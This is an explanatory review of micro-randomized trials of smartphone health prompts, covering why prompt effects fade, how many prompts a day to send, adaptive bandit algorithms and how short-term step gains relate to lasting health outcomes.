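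The wording of the Drink Less prompts made little difference. The team wrote the 30 new messages to persuade users that particular features could help them drink less, but the plain diary reminder did about as well (a ratio of 3.66, against 3.39 for the new messages). Receiving an alert may matter more than the argument in it, at least for getting users to open an app.

It is unclear whether prompts keep people using Drink Less for longer. Bell and colleagues assigned some other new users to a fixed policy for the whole month, either a daily reminder at 11 a.m. (120 people) or no prompts (97 people). They dated dropout from the start of seven straight days without opening the app. The median time to dropout was 11 days with the daily reminder, 11 days with the random prompts and 7 days with none. By day 23, 69% of the daily-reminder group and 73% of the no-prompt group had dropped out. The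 differences between the three groups were consistent with chance (p = 0.42). The researchers conclude that neither prompting policy prolonged use, but they recruited only about 600 of the 2,000 users they had planned for, so the trial could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit.

The JOOL trial is even less informative about longer-run use. As far as the data could show, its prompts had about the same effect throughout the 12 weeks, so Bidargaddi and colleagues suggest that prompts may slow the rate at which people stop using the app. But every user in the trial was eligible for prompts, so there was no prompt-free group to compare dropout rates with. The small average effect also applies to a selected group. Of the 3,300 people who had the app installed, the trial excluded the 62% who had notifications switched off.

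Sending tips at better times might raise their effect above the 4% average. The estimated effect was largest at 12:30 p.m. on weekends, when a tip made people about 12% more likely to complete their ratings. The researchers treat this finding as exploratory, and the overall difference between weekends and weekdays was not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

### When the app is also the measuring instrument

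Drink Less users record their drinks in a diary in the app. Bell and colleagues decided against using the diary to test whether prompts reduced drinking, because it had large gaps and people often filled in several days at once.

Even a tidier diary would have had a problem, because a prompt can change what people record without changing what they do. Suppose a user picks a low-salt lunch on 40% of days, whether or not she gets a prompt. She logs half of those lunches on prompted days, when the prompt gets her to open the app, and a quarter of them on other days. Her log will show a low-salt lunch on 20% of prompted days and 10% of unprompted days. The prompt will appear to have doubled her healthy eating, although it only made her twice as likely to log it. As with unanswered surveys, gaps in a log bias the result only if the prompt affects them, which is likely whenever its main effect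 is to get people to open the app.

This makes it harder to attribute the diet result in myBPmyLife to missing records. Golbus notes that participants may have chosen lower-sodium food without recording it. But missing records would hide a real improvement only if people logged a smaller share of their good choices after a prompt, even though the prompt had just made them more likely to use the app. That could happen if, for example, someone looked up a soup in the shop, bought it and felt no need to log it. Still, extra app use would more likely lead to extra logging, and the logs contained no increase. The argument would be stronger if the trial had measured app use over the same 24 hours as food choices, since the Drink Less figures suggest that a prompt's effect on app use shrinks after the first hour.

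### Trials that used sensors

Sensors avoid this problem because they keep recording whether or not the user opens the app. Phillips, Bourke and colleagues (2026) used them in *A pilot effectiveness study of a just-in-time micro-randomized controlled trial* to test Active Family, a programme for stay-at-home parents of three- and four-year-olds. Parents received a text message with a short survey seven times a day for two weeks. If they were at home with a child who was awake and not already active, they had a 50% chance of then receiving an activity idea suited to the weather and to who was with them. Parent and child both wore accelerometers, which measure movement.

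In the hour after an activity idea, children did 0.36 minutes less moderate-to-vigorous activity than after a survey alone (interval 1.50 less to 0.78 more), while parents did 0.79 minutes more (interval 1.54 less to 3.14 more). Only 18 pairs supplied usable data. The interval for parents includes the effect the team had planned to detect, which works out at about 1.8 minutes, so the trial is weak evidence that the ideas don't work on parents.

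The comparison in Active Family was also narrower than in the other trials. Parents had to answer questions about what their child was doing whether or not they then received an idea, and some said that taking part made them more aware of how much time they spent sitting. Because both conditions included the questions, the trial could not detect whether the questions themselves got people moving. Parents also complained that ideas arrived at mealtimes or while they were getting an older child ready for school, and that the texts kept them on their phones around their children.

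The evening-snacking trial had a more direct biological measure. Zhao, Bidargaddi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficacy of just-in-time nudging in reducing evening snacking*, recruited adults with type 2 diabetes who snacked after dinner at least three nights a week. Participants photographed their dinner so that the app could record when they had eaten. On about half the evenings, chosen at random, it sent one of seven picture messages that people with diabetes had helped design. A glucose sensor tracked their blood sugar from 90 minutes after dinner until 4 a.m. The sensors covered 780 nights, 410 of them with a message, and the messages had no detectable effect on the rise in blood sugar (p = 0.78).

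*Diabetes, Obesity and Metabolism* published the full results in October 2026. According to *Напоминания в телефоне от ночных перекусов при диабете помогли ненадолго*, a summary of the paper by the Russian physician Хусаинов, the messages suggested things like a walk, a book or a healthier snack, and participants opened almost 90% of them.

The 2023 abstract nevertheless called the evidence promising, based on a second analysis that the team devised after the trial. This analysis kept only 157 of 386 sets of nights, dropping those with unstable glucose readings, those in which participants opened the message late and those in which they broke the trial's rules. In the remaining sets, blood sugar rose less on prompted nights. But selecting nights by how people responded to the prompt undermines the randomization. Someone who opens a message promptly may be having a quiet evening at home, and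 the team can't apply the same filter to evenings without a message. The first analysis, which kept every complete set, is more reliable.

Evidence from other kinds of trials is similarly uncertain. The *Systematic review of dynamically tailored eHealth interventions targeting physical activity* (2025), which covers programmes for people with chronic diseases, found that participants often improved over time, but evidence that they improved more than control groups was inconclusive.

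### What a null average can hide

Prompts can occasionally work very well even if their average effect is near zero. Suppose that in myBPmyLife one activity prompt in 30 led to a five-minute walk of about 500 steps, and the other 29 did nothing. The average gain would be about 17 steps, which is within the trial's interval. A coach that could recognize the right moment would then be worth having, because it could avoid sending 29 useless prompts for every useful one.

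Searching for the people and moments for which prompts work can easily turn up patterns that aren't there. In Active Family, the ideas seemed to do more for children's activity in pleasant weather than in the cold, and more when no other adults were around. Phillips and colleagues reported 48 such comparisons, counting trends over time, and four were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce two or three. The researchers warn that these findings could be noise.

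The one encouraging result for steps in myBPmyLife was among participants who walked less than average before the trial. Activity prompts raised their steps in the next hour by 4% (interval 0% to 8%). This may also be chance, since Golbus looked at several such subgroups. An effect in this group is at least plausible, because participants overall averaged 7,408 steps a day at the start and many may have had little room to improve. But even if the effect is real, it probably adds fewer than 20 steps in that hour.

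The average also includes prompts that nobody saw. myBPmyLife treated a participant as available if her watch had recorded a heart rate in the previous half hour, but she may not have been wearing the watch when the prompt arrived, and may not have read the prompt even if she was. The effect of reading a prompt could therefore be larger than the effect of sending one. But a company deciding whether to send prompts should consider the effect of sending them, because its own users will miss some too.

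Finally, a benefit can appear early in a trial and then fade, which an average over the whole trial would not show. This may have happened with evening snacking. According to Хусаинов, an exploratory analysis found that blood sugar rose less on prompted evenings early in the two weeks, but that this benefit disappeared as people got used to the messages. Golbus checked for a similar pattern in steps and found none. The diet prompts' effect on app use declined over the six months but was still clear at the end.

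## Why prompts lose their effect over weeks

HeartSteps is the clearest example of prompts that worked well at first and then faded. The app sent walking suggestions and "anti-sedentary" suggestions to break up sitting. Participants in the six-week trial were available at roughly 80% of its decision points, according to *Dynamic Causal Mediation Analysis for Intensive Longitudinal Data* (2025). *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019), which reports the main results, gives 44 participants in its abstract, but later analyses such as *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data* (2024) use 37.

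Participants took 253 steps on average in the half hour after a decision point. Compared with sending nothing, suggestions changed that count as follows:

| Type of suggestion | At the start of the trial | Average over six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Either type | +66% (167 steps) | +14% (35 steps) |
| Walking | +107% (271 steps) | +24% (59 steps) |
| Anti-sedentary | not reported | no detectable effect |

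The starting effects (p < 0.01) and the average effect of walking suggestions (p = 0.02) are unlikely to be due to chance. The average effect of both types of suggestion together is borderline (p = 0.06).

If the decline was steady, these figures would put the effect at zero in about the fourth week and below zero for the last two weeks, so it more likely fell fast at first and then levelled off. The starting figure for walking suggestions also looks too high. To average 271 extra steps, people would have had to take a full five-minute walk after more than half of the suggestions, including those they may not have noticed. The decline is probably real, but the initial effect may have been smaller than reported.

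The result for anti-sedentary suggestions is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who follows the app's suggestion by standing up and stretching for a minute adds almost nothing to their step count.

### VALENTINE and HeartSteps II

VALENTINE tested text messages in 108 people starting cardiac rehabilitation, a supervised exercise programme for people recovering from heart problems. The system had a 25% chance of sending an activity text at each of four times a day for six months, and people got slightly less than one a day on average. *Text Messages to Promote Physical Activity in Patients with Cardiovascular Disease*, by Golbus, Shi and colleagues, analysed the two types of smartwatch separately because the watches measure activity differently.

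Among the 40 Fitbit users, a text raised steps in the next hour by 17% during the first 30 days (95% interval 7% to 28%) and had no effect after that. Among the 68 Apple Watch users, the effect was 10% in the first 30 days (−1% to 20%), 1% from day 31 to day 120 (−4% to 5%) and 6% from day 121 to day 182 (0% to 11%).

The Fitbit results resemble those of HeartSteps. The Apple Watch results are harder to interpret, because if repetition alone had made the effect vanish, it should not have come back while the texts continued. The effect may not have changed at all, since a constant effect of 4% would fall within all three intervals. The difference between the groups may not be due to the watches. Participants got the watch that worked with their own phone, so the groups could have differed in many other ways.

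The University of Michigan's *Physical activity improves early with text messages in patients with heart problems* attributes the fading effect to patients getting used to the messages. That is plausible, but the trial did not test it against other explanations.

HeartSteps II ran for a year, long enough to show whether an effect that fades later returns. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* (Spruijt-Metz, Marlin and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial, which had 96 inactive, overweight adults. It randomized a motivational message each morning, walking suggestions five times a day, and anti-sedentary suggestions whenever a participant's Fitbit had counted fewer than 150 steps in 40 minutes. The registry entry, the University of Southern California's *Developing Dynamic Theories for Behavior Change*, lists the trial as completed.

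*A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* (De La Torre, El Mistiri and colleagues, 2025) doesn't show whether the prompts lost their effect, because its model assumes that the relationship between messages and behaviour stayed the same all year. The model also covers only ten participants, selected partly because less than 40% of their data were missing, so people who had tired of the prompts would have been less likely to be included.

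In the model, all ten participants viewed more app pages on days when they received more messages. Walking showed no such increase, and if anything the association was slightly negative. The system sent anti-sedentary suggestions only to people who had been sitting, so inactive days would have produced more messages, and the negative association doesn't mean that the messages discouraged walking.

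### Seven possible causes of a decline

A prompt's effect can shrink because people do less after prompts or because they do more without them. At the start of HeartSteps, people walked roughly 420 steps with a suggestion and 253 without. The estimated effect would be zero by the fifth week if the suggestions had stopped working and both figures were 253, but also if the suggestions had succeeded and people walked 420 steps even without one.

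In psychology, habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus that recovers after a rest or a change of stimulus. A person who no longer notices a clock ticking will notice it again after a week away, or if it starts to chime. Response also usually falls faster when the stimulus comes more often. Researchers often use the term more loosely, for any decline. De La Torre and colleagues describe habituation as a reduced response that results from overstimulation, which could also describe someone who is fed up. A falling response curve alone does not show that a decline is habituation, but researchers can also test whether the response recovers and whether it falls faster with more frequent prompts.

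Prompts can also lose their effect for reasons other than habituation. A burdened user still notices every prompt but finds it annoying. When content is repetitive, the user still looks at her phone when it buzzes, but she has already read the tip. Dropout can lower the average response across all users even if those who remain respond as strongly as ever. Seasonal changes can make a suggestion less suitable, such as a prompt to walk outside in January. A ceiling effect occurs when people are already so active that they have little room to do more. Users may also have formed a habit and no longer need prompting.

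The explanations make different predictions:

| Cause | After a rest from prompts | After new content | With fewer prompts | Activity at unprompted moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Effect recovers | Recovers if the change is noticeable | Slower decline | Unchanged |
| Burden | Recovers if the annoyance passes | Little change | Slower decline | Unchanged, or lower if she gives up on the programme |
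| Repetitive content | Little change while she remembers the messages | Recovers | Slower decline, as the messages last longer | Unchanged |
| Dropout | No recovery among those who have left | No recovery among those who have left | Fewer people may leave | Unknown if they take off the watch |
| Season | Depends on the date | Recovers only if it suits the season | Same decline | Changes with the season, prompts or no prompts |
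| Ceiling | No recovery | No recovery | Same decline | High, including in people who never had prompts |
| Habit | No recovery, and none needed | No recovery, and none needed | Habit may form more slowly | Higher than in people who never had prompts |

No single test separates all seven explanations. If prompts work again after a break, that suggests habituation, but the break may also have relieved burden. Changing the messages but not their frequency would help distinguish the two, because a burdened user objects to being interrupted whatever the message. People who have formed a habit and people who have reached a ceiling are both active without prompts, and only a comparison group can show whether the prompts made them active.

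Dropout is easy to mistake for a change in how people respond. Suppose a suggestion adds 100 steps for everyone in week one. By week six, 40% of users have stopped looking at the app but still wear the wristband. The average effect is now 60 steps, although the people who still read the suggestions respond as much as before. If those 40% had also taken off their wristbands, or had disabled prompts and so become unavailable, the calculation would have excluded them and the estimate would have stayed at 100.

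Several causes can also operate at once. One participant may have formed a habit while another has stopped reading the prompts. The coach should leave the first alone and try something different with the second, but evaluators can't see this from the average.

### Which tests the trials have run

Neither HeartSteps nor VALENTINE scheduled a rest from prompts, but their random draws produced short ones by chance. These were rare in HeartSteps because the app sent something at nearly half of all decision points, so a participant would have had only one or two days without a suggestion in six weeks. VALENTINE sent texts less often, so each participant should have had about four separate runs of three or more days without one, or more than 400 runs across the trial. Researchers could compare the effect of the first text after such a run with the effect of texts that closely followed others. This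 would be a fair test of recovery after a few days, because the draws created the gaps, but it would reveal little about recovery that takes weeks.

VALENTINE also came close to testing whether new content helps. The texts depended partly on the stage of rehabilitation, with changes after day 30 and day 120 (Atluri, 2026, *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity*). The effect disappeared despite the first change. After the second, it returned for Apple Watch users but not for Fitbit users. This is weak evidence, because everyone got the new texts at the same stage, just as their rehabilitation was changing. To test new content properly, researchers would have to introduce it at random times.

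Repeated wording is unlikely to have caused the early decline in VALENTINE, because the library had 284 activity texts and each participant received fewer than 30 in the first month. Some texts may still have seemed interchangeable. Half the texts included the participant's preferred name, which made no detectable difference with either watch. Walking texts did slightly better than anti-sedentary ones among Apple Watch users (ratio 1.08, interval 1.00 to 1.17), but no better among Fitbit users.

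*Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence* (Fuchs, Brügger and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial under way in Switzerland that will test whether some messages lose their effect faster than others. Participants photograph three meals a day for 28 days. At each mealtime, those who haven't yet logged the meal receive one of three reminders at random. One stresses the money they will lose by not logging, one reports how consistently they have logged so far, and one is neutral. The team expects to publish results in the second quarter of 2027. If responses to all three reminders decline together, however, the researchers won't be able to tell whether people have grown used to reminders or are tired of photographing their food, because the trial has no condition without a reminder.

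The best evidence on dose comes from HeartSteps. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) found that suggestions had smaller effects when a participant had recently received more of them. Later activity was lower too. Much of the variation in recent dose was random, so this resembles an experiment that assigns people different doses. But recent dose starts at zero for everyone and builds up over the first week or two, when the effect may have been falling for other reasons. The team also tried several ways of measuring dose and chose one for which the relationship was statistically significant, which tends to exaggerate the relationship.

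A comparison of two trials suggests that the number of prompts is not all that matters. The effect in HeartSteps had probably disappeared after about four weeks and some 70 suggestions, while the effect among Fitbit users in VALENTINE had disappeared after a similar time but fewer than 30 texts. This is weak evidence, because VALENTINE's heart patients in Michigan may differ too much from the healthy inactive adults in HeartSteps. A trial that randomly assigned people to one, three or five prompts a day would give a much clearer answer.

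HeartSteps can't show whether people formed a habit, because it had no group without suggestions. A reanalysis in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* suggests that early suggestions may have affected activity in week six, which is compatible with a habit. VALENTINE had a control group that wore the same watches and received no texts, so researchers can compare the two groups' steps at unprompted moments. But the texted group also had an app with activity goals, which could explain any difference.

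In VALENTINE, the season probably did not cause the fall after the first month, because people joined over 17 months and reached day 31 at different times of year. Only two people formally withdrew, and half of the participants stayed for at least 180 days. Some may have stopped reading the texts, but the trial did not record whether anyone opened them. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* excluded ten of the 37 HeartSteps participants because they had never interacted with the app, so silent dropout can be substantial.

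Atluri raises the possibility of a ceiling effect, since VALENTINE's participants were already fairly active. If that were the main problem, the less active participants should have responded better than the more active ones. In the first month they responded slightly worse with both watches, though the differences were within chance. Participants could still have reached a ceiling later, as rehabilitation made them fitter.

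### Algorithms that expect prompts to wear out

An ordinary bandit algorithm treats a message's effect as constant in a given situation. If the effect is falling, the algorithm's estimate will be too high because it still includes old successes. The algorithm may also stop sending a message permanently when a week's pause would have restored its effect.

Li, Mintz and colleagues (2025), in *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, give each option a state that changes with use. They build on a 2020 framework called ROGUE, short for "reducing or gaining unknown efficacy". In their simplest version, the state follows this equation:

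xₜ₊₁ = A·xₜ + B·πₜ + K

Here xₜ is the current state of a message for one user, which can represent how fresh the message is. πₜ is 1 if the coach uses the message at time t and 0 otherwise. A is the share of the current state that carries over to the next decision point, B is the effect of using the message, and K is a constant that pulls the state back up. If A is between 0 and 1 and B is negative, repeated use makes the message stale. If the coach stops using it, the state recovers towards K/(1 − A).

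The expected result of using the message is C·xₜ + D·θ, where xₜ is the message's freshness, θ is the part of its effect that doesn't wear off, and C and D set how much each one matters. The algorithm chooses a message by Thompson sampling over both x and θ, then updates its estimates for that message from what the user did. For the other messages, it only updates x, using the equation for how freshness changes over time. A message that the coach hasn't used for a week can therefore regain a high predicted effect.

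Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on office workers simulated with a model fitted to data from a micro-randomized trial. Every half hour, the system could send a prompt to stand, send one to move, or stay silent. They report that their method reduced sitting by nearly a minute more per half hour than the next best algorithm, although an older ROGUE algorithm came close. The simulated workers habituated and recovered according to the same equation the method assumes, so the test shows that the method works under that assumption but doesn't show whether the assumption holds for real people.

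Like other algorithms that learn during a trial, this one needs clipped probabilities. In a separate simulation with 15 participants, the unclipped versions fell short of the researchers' target for detecting real differences between messages. The clipped versions met the target but performed moderately worse.

Liao and colleagues took a simpler approach for HeartSteps V2, a 90-day trial in people with mildly raised blood pressure, separate from the year-long HeartSteps II. Their algorithm keeps a running dosage for each user:

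Xₜ₊₁ = 0.95·Xₜ + (1 if the app has sent any suggestion since the last decision point, otherwise 0)

With five decision points a day, a suggestion's contribution to dosage halves in a little under three days. A user who gets one suggestion a day averages a dosage of about 4, and one who gets a suggestion at every decision point approaches 20.

Each night, the algorithm estimates how much a suggestion would raise steps in the next half hour and how much the added dosage would reduce later activity. It sends a suggestion with a probability equal to its estimated chance that the gain exceeds the loss, kept between 0.1 and 0.8. In simulations based on the first HeartSteps trial, this did better for 29 of 37 participants than a bandit that accounted only for the next half hour.

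The first real users exposed two weaknesses in the algorithm. One participant responded strongly at first, but the estimated effect began to fall around 10 July 2019. The algorithm did not reduce its suggestions much until 16 July, and the researchers concluded that it should have reacted sooner. For another participant, the estimated effect fell below zero, yet the algorithm continued to send suggestions with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, or one to two a day if the person was always available. The researchers thought this was probably too many and began revising the algorithm.

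Neither algorithm identifies the cause of the decline. Both are designed to pause a prompt that is losing its effect, which makes sense if the user has habituated to it and does no harm if the user has formed a habit. If the messages have become repetitive, the designers would do better to write new ones. If the user has stopped reading the messages, pausing them won't help.

### How many prompts a day is too many

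An invented example shows why the number of prompts per day matters so much. A fresh prompt adds 100 steps, and a later one adds 100 × e⁻ʰ, where h measures how used to prompts the person has become. Each prompt adds 0.2 to h, and h halves overnight. From one morning to the next, h follows the state equation above with A = 0.5, B = 0.1 for each prompt and K = 0, though a high value now means that prompts have less effect.

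With one prompt a day, h settles at 0.2 each morning. The prompt raises it to 0.4, and it falls back to 0.2 overnight. Each prompt adds 100 × e⁻⁰·², or about 82 steps. With five prompts a day, h settles at 1.0 in the morning and reaches 2.0 by night. The five prompts add about 37, 30, 25, 20 and 17 steps, or about 128 in total.

| Prompts a day | Average steps per prompt | Total extra steps a day |
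|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 82 |
| 2 | 61 | 122 |
| 3 | 46 | 137 |
| 4 | 34 | 136 |
| 5 | 26 | 128 |
| 10 | 6 | 65 |

Sending five prompts a day instead of one interrupts people five times as often for 46 more steps. Three prompts a day would produce more steps than five, while ten would produce fewer than a single daily prompt. These totals don't include any burden on users, so the best number is even lower if prompts also annoy people.

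A short test would miss this loss of effect. On the first day, five prompts would add about 349 steps and a single prompt would add 100, so five a day would look clearly better. But five prompts would add 212 steps on the second day and about 130 by the end of the week.

A longer micro-randomized trial could also mislead. In the steady state, the fifth prompt of the day still adds 17 steps in its own half hour, so its estimated proximal effect would be positive. But dropping it would raise the daily total of added steps from 128 to 136, because the other four prompts would work better. A company that kept every prompt with a positive effect would therefore keep one that lowers the total. To detect this, researchers have to measure how a prompt changes the response to later ones, or compare whole schedules.

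The best dose also depends heavily on how quickly people recover. If h fell by only a fifth overnight instead of a half, one prompt a day would add about 45 steps and five would add about 6 in total. Researchers can't reliably tell quick recovery from slow recovery when prompts arrive at a steady rate. They would learn more by pausing the prompts for random periods of a few days to a few weeks, then measuring how people respond to the first prompt afterwards.

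## Whether short-term effects add up to lasting benefit

Designers measure steps in the half hour after a prompt because they expect those steps to lead to longer-term benefits, such as a walking habit or lower blood pressure. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions: Experimental Design Considerations* (Walton, Collins and colleagues, 2020) describes this expectation as a causal chain in which a prompt changes a proximal outcome, which then changes the distal outcome, either directly or through intermediate outcomes. The HeartSteps team expected a suggestion to produce a short walk, and many short walks to raise people's average daily step count over the 42-day study.

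A micro-randomized trial normally tests only the first link. For the rest, researchers have relied on behavioural theory, according to *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*.

### Where the chain can break

Improving the proximal outcome may not lead to improvement in the distal one. Researchers call a short-term measure that stands in for a long-term one a surrogate, and it fails when a programme improves it but not the long-term outcome. *Artificial intelligence applications in exercise and physical activity for public health* summarizes a possible case, a trial by Persell and colleagues in 333 adults with uncontrolled high blood pressure. Everyone got a home blood pressure monitor. Half also got a conversational AI coach, and the other half got a simple tracking app. After six months, the coached group felt significantly more confident about controlling their blood pressure, but their systolic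 pressure was only 2.0 mmHg lower than the other group's (95% interval 4.9 lower to 0.8 higher). A designer who had chosen confidence as the proximal outcome would have concluded that the coach worked. However, the interval includes a worthwhile fall in blood pressure, so the trial doesn't prove that confidence is a bad surrogate.

An intervention can also change the right behavior by too little to improve health. HeartSteps participants got about 2.4 suggestions a day, and each suggestion added an average of 35 steps. That adds up to 84 extra steps a day, or less than a minute of walking. The myBPmyLife package increased walking and cut salt but did not lower blood pressure more than self-monitoring did. Its effects on behavior, though larger, may also have been too small.

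Compensation is harder to detect. A user who walks 120 extra steps after a lunchtime prompt may then take 100 fewer in the evening, so her daily total rises by only 20. She might also reward herself with a pastry, which matters if the programme is meant to reduce her weight. Researchers can detect the lost evening steps by counting her steps for the whole day, but they can't detect the pastry without measuring what she eats.

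A prompt can work now but make later prompts less effective, since the user may pay less attention to them or turn messages off. Analysts who study each half hour separately can measure how past prompts weaken the current one, but their estimate of the current prompt's effect doesn't include how it weakens later ones.

### The distal causal excursion effect

*Distal Causal Excursion Effects* proposes a way to measure a single prompt's effect on an outcome at the end of the trial. Imagine running the trial twice with the same people. In both runs the app draws at random as usual, except at one decision point, say lunchtime on day 12. In one run it sends a prompt then if the user is available, and in the other it stays silent. Afterwards the random draws resume in both. The distal causal excursion effect is the average difference in the final outcome between the two runs:

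τ(t, s) = E[ Y(D, prompt at t) − Y(D, silence at t) | Sₜ = s ]

Here Y is the distal outcome, such as average daily steps in the last week. D is the trial's randomization rule, which applies at every decision point except t. As before, E is an average and Sₜ = s restricts it to a situation of interest, such as being at home.

The proximal version compares outcomes soon after the prompt, before later prompts can matter much. The distal version compares outcomes weeks later, so the effect also includes all the consequences of later random draws and people's reactions to them.

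The two versions also treat availability differently. The proximal effect is an average over available moments only. The distal effect averages over everyone, including people who were unavailable at t and so got no prompt in either run. With no restriction on the situation, it works out as

τ(t) = P(Iₜ = 1) × (average difference in Y among users available at t)

Suppose a prompt would add 50 steps to the final daily average of an available user. If 80% of users are available, the distal effect is 40 steps. If only 40% are available, it is 20 steps, even though the effect on those who receive the prompt is the same.

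The distal effect can also include benefits that the proximal outcome misses. Suppose a prompt teaches people something that adds 5 steps a day by the end of the trial. It also makes them 20 percentage points more likely to plan tomorrow's walk, and planning adds 30 steps. The total effect is 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 11 steps a day, whether or not anyone walked in the half hour after the message.

Analysts estimate the effect using the weights from the proximal method and a rough prediction of each person's final outcome. As before, a poor prediction doesn't bias the result in large samples. In simulated trials with 30 decision points, the estimates were close to correct on average with as few as 30 participants, and the 95% intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time. Two established methods for repeated treatments were badly biased, though neither was designed to estimate this effect.

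An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. In the proximal analysis of HeartSteps, each participant supplied up to 210 outcomes and served partly as her own comparison. In a distal analysis, each participant supplies one outcome, so the comparison is between people, and HeartSteps had only 37 of them. Adding more decision points per person doesn't solve this problem.

### When prompts get in each other's way

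In the same paper's simple model of burden, the distal effect depends on the prompting rate. Each prompt adds b to the distal outcome, but each pair of prompts at consecutive decision points subtracts a. If the app prompts with probability p at each decision point, a prompt has probability p of following another and probability p of preceding one, so its average effect is about b − 2ap.

Suppose b is 10 steps and a is 8 steps. For comparison, suppose the immediate response to a prompt is also 10 steps, or 2 if the prompt directly follows another. The proximal effect is then 10 − 8p, because it counts only the loss from the previous prompt.

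| Probability of a prompt | Proximal effect | Distal effect | Total gain per decision point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.4 | 6.8 | 1.68 |
| 0.6 | 5.2 | 0.4 | 3.12 |
| 0.7 | 4.4 | −1.2 | 3.08 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | −4.4 | 2.52 |

At a prompt probability of 0.7, the average prompt appears to help in the half hour after it is sent but lowers the final outcome. The same thing happened in the earlier example, where the fifth prompt of the day added 17 steps but reduced the day's total. The distal effect can reveal this harm because it includes how much each prompt weakens the next one.

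A programme with a negative distal effect can still be beneficial overall. The last column gives the programme's total benefit compared with no prompts, bp − ap² per decision point, which is still 3.08 at a probability of 0.7. The distal effect is the slope of that total, so it shows whether slightly more or slightly less prompting would help. Here the total peaks at a probability of 0.625, so the slope at 0.7 is negative (−1.2) and slightly less prompting would help. A company that scrapped its prompts because of the −1.2 would lose nearly all of the benefit it could have had.

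The designer can do better still by considering whether the user was prompted at the previous decision point. At a probability of 0.6, the average distal effect of 0.4 combines an effect of 5.2 when the user was not prompted last time with one of −2.8 when they were. That suggests never prompting twice in a row. In this model, prompting at every other decision point gains 5 per decision point, well above the most that independent random draws can achieve. Real fatigue probably lasts longer than one decision point, so the best schedule for actual users would have wider gaps.

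### When a prompt costs future opportunities

*Distal Causal Excursion Effects* works through a case with two decision points, in which a prompt at the first makes the user less likely to be available at the second. The first prompt directly adds b₁ to the final outcome, and the second adds b₂. If the app sends the second prompt to available users with probability p, and the first prompt lowers the probability of being available by r, the distal effect of the first prompt is b₁ − b₂pr.

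Even if a message leads only a few people to disable prompts, the lost benefit over a whole programme can exceed the immediate gain. For example, an alarming message might add an average of 50 steps per recipient immediately but lead 3% of recipients to disable prompts permanently. Those people would otherwise have been available at another 100 decision points, each with a 60% chance of a prompt worth 35 steps. The expected loss is 0.03 × 100 × 0.6 × 35 = 63 steps per recipient, so the message causes a net loss of 13 steps, even though a proximal analysis would show a gain of 50.

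Lower availability isn't always a bad sign, however. HeartSteps treated people who were already walking as unavailable, so a suggestion that helped someone form a walking habit would also have reduced her availability. The distal outcome includes the steps she takes on her own, so the method can count them as a benefit of the suggestion. An evaluator who counted unavailable moments as failures would treat the new habit as a harm.

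### What the HeartSteps data show about week six

The paper applies its method to the first HeartSteps trial to estimate how suggestions in weeks one to five affected average daily steps in week six, a rough measure of habit. The estimated average effect of a suggestion was 69 more steps a day in week six, with a 95% interval from −107 to 245.

A second analysis let the effect change steadily over time. The estimated effect was 344 steps a day (−74 to 761) for the first suggestion of the trial, and it changed by −3.4 (−7.5 to 0.7) with each further decision point.

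All of these intervals include zero, so the data don't establish that suggestions had any lasting effect, or that early ones had more than late ones. The paper nevertheless concludes that early suggestions may be especially important and recommends concentrating support near the start of a programme. Early suggestions might well build confidence and momentum, while late ones reach people who have already formed a habit or stopped reading. But this hypothesis needs testing in another trial, and it is a weak basis for redesigning a coach.

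The size of the estimates is another reason for caution. The figure of 69 is already discounted for unavailable moments, so it corresponds to about 86 steps a day for each suggestion the app actually sent. Each participant received roughly 84 suggestions over the five weeks. If their effects simply added up, they would account for about 7,200 steps a day, nearly as many as myBPmyLife participants took in total when they joined. The straight line has a similar problem, because it reaches zero around day 21 and implies that the last suggestion of week five reduced walking in week six by almost 250 steps a day. A more flexible curve peaks at the end of the first week instead of at the first suggestion, and reaches zero around the end of the second week. With 37 outcomes, the shape of the curve could be mostly noise.

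A realistic effect would have been far too small for this trial to detect. If all the suggestions together added a generous 500 steps a day in week six, each would have contributed about 6 steps. Narrowing the interval for the average effect to plus or minus 5 steps would take about 46,000 participants, assuming they varied as much as the original 37. The method could still be useful to a company with a large user base if it randomizes its prompts and records the probabilities it used. For a research team, measuring the combined effect of all the prompts is much more practical.

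The outcome, steps in week six, also doesn't show what people did once left alone, because the app was still sending random suggestions that week. An early suggestion might have affected week six only by making someone more responsive to the suggestions she got then, and the paper acknowledges that the result could have been different if the suggestions had stopped. Week-six steps also wouldn't reveal compensation earlier in the trial, such as a user walking at lunch on day 10 and resting that evening. Average steps over all 42 days would include both the walk and the rest, but would mix lasting change with the immediate response.

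### Trials of whole programmes

Researchers usually test whether a coach improves health by randomizing people once, to one programme or another, and waiting. The best example for an AI coach is *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (2025), in which Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues recruited 368 overweight or obese adults with prediabetes (blood sugar above normal but below the level for diabetes). Half were referred to an automated programme with an app and a connected scale, and the others to human coaches who worked remotely.

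The main outcome described in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* combined several clinical goals at 12 months. Participants had to keep their HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over roughly the past three months, below 6.5%. They also had to either lose at least 5% of their weight, lose at least 4% and meet an activity goal, or lower their HbA1c by at least 0.2 percentage points. In the AI group, 31.7% succeeded, compared with 31.9% in the human-coached group.

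The trial had a noninferiority design, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than an established one by more than a margin set in advance, and the AI programme passed. *Artificial intelligence in obesity management* gives the lower bound on the difference as −8.2 percentage points, so the AI programme could still have been somewhat worse. At that bound, about a quarter fewer people would reach the goals with the AI programme than with the established one.

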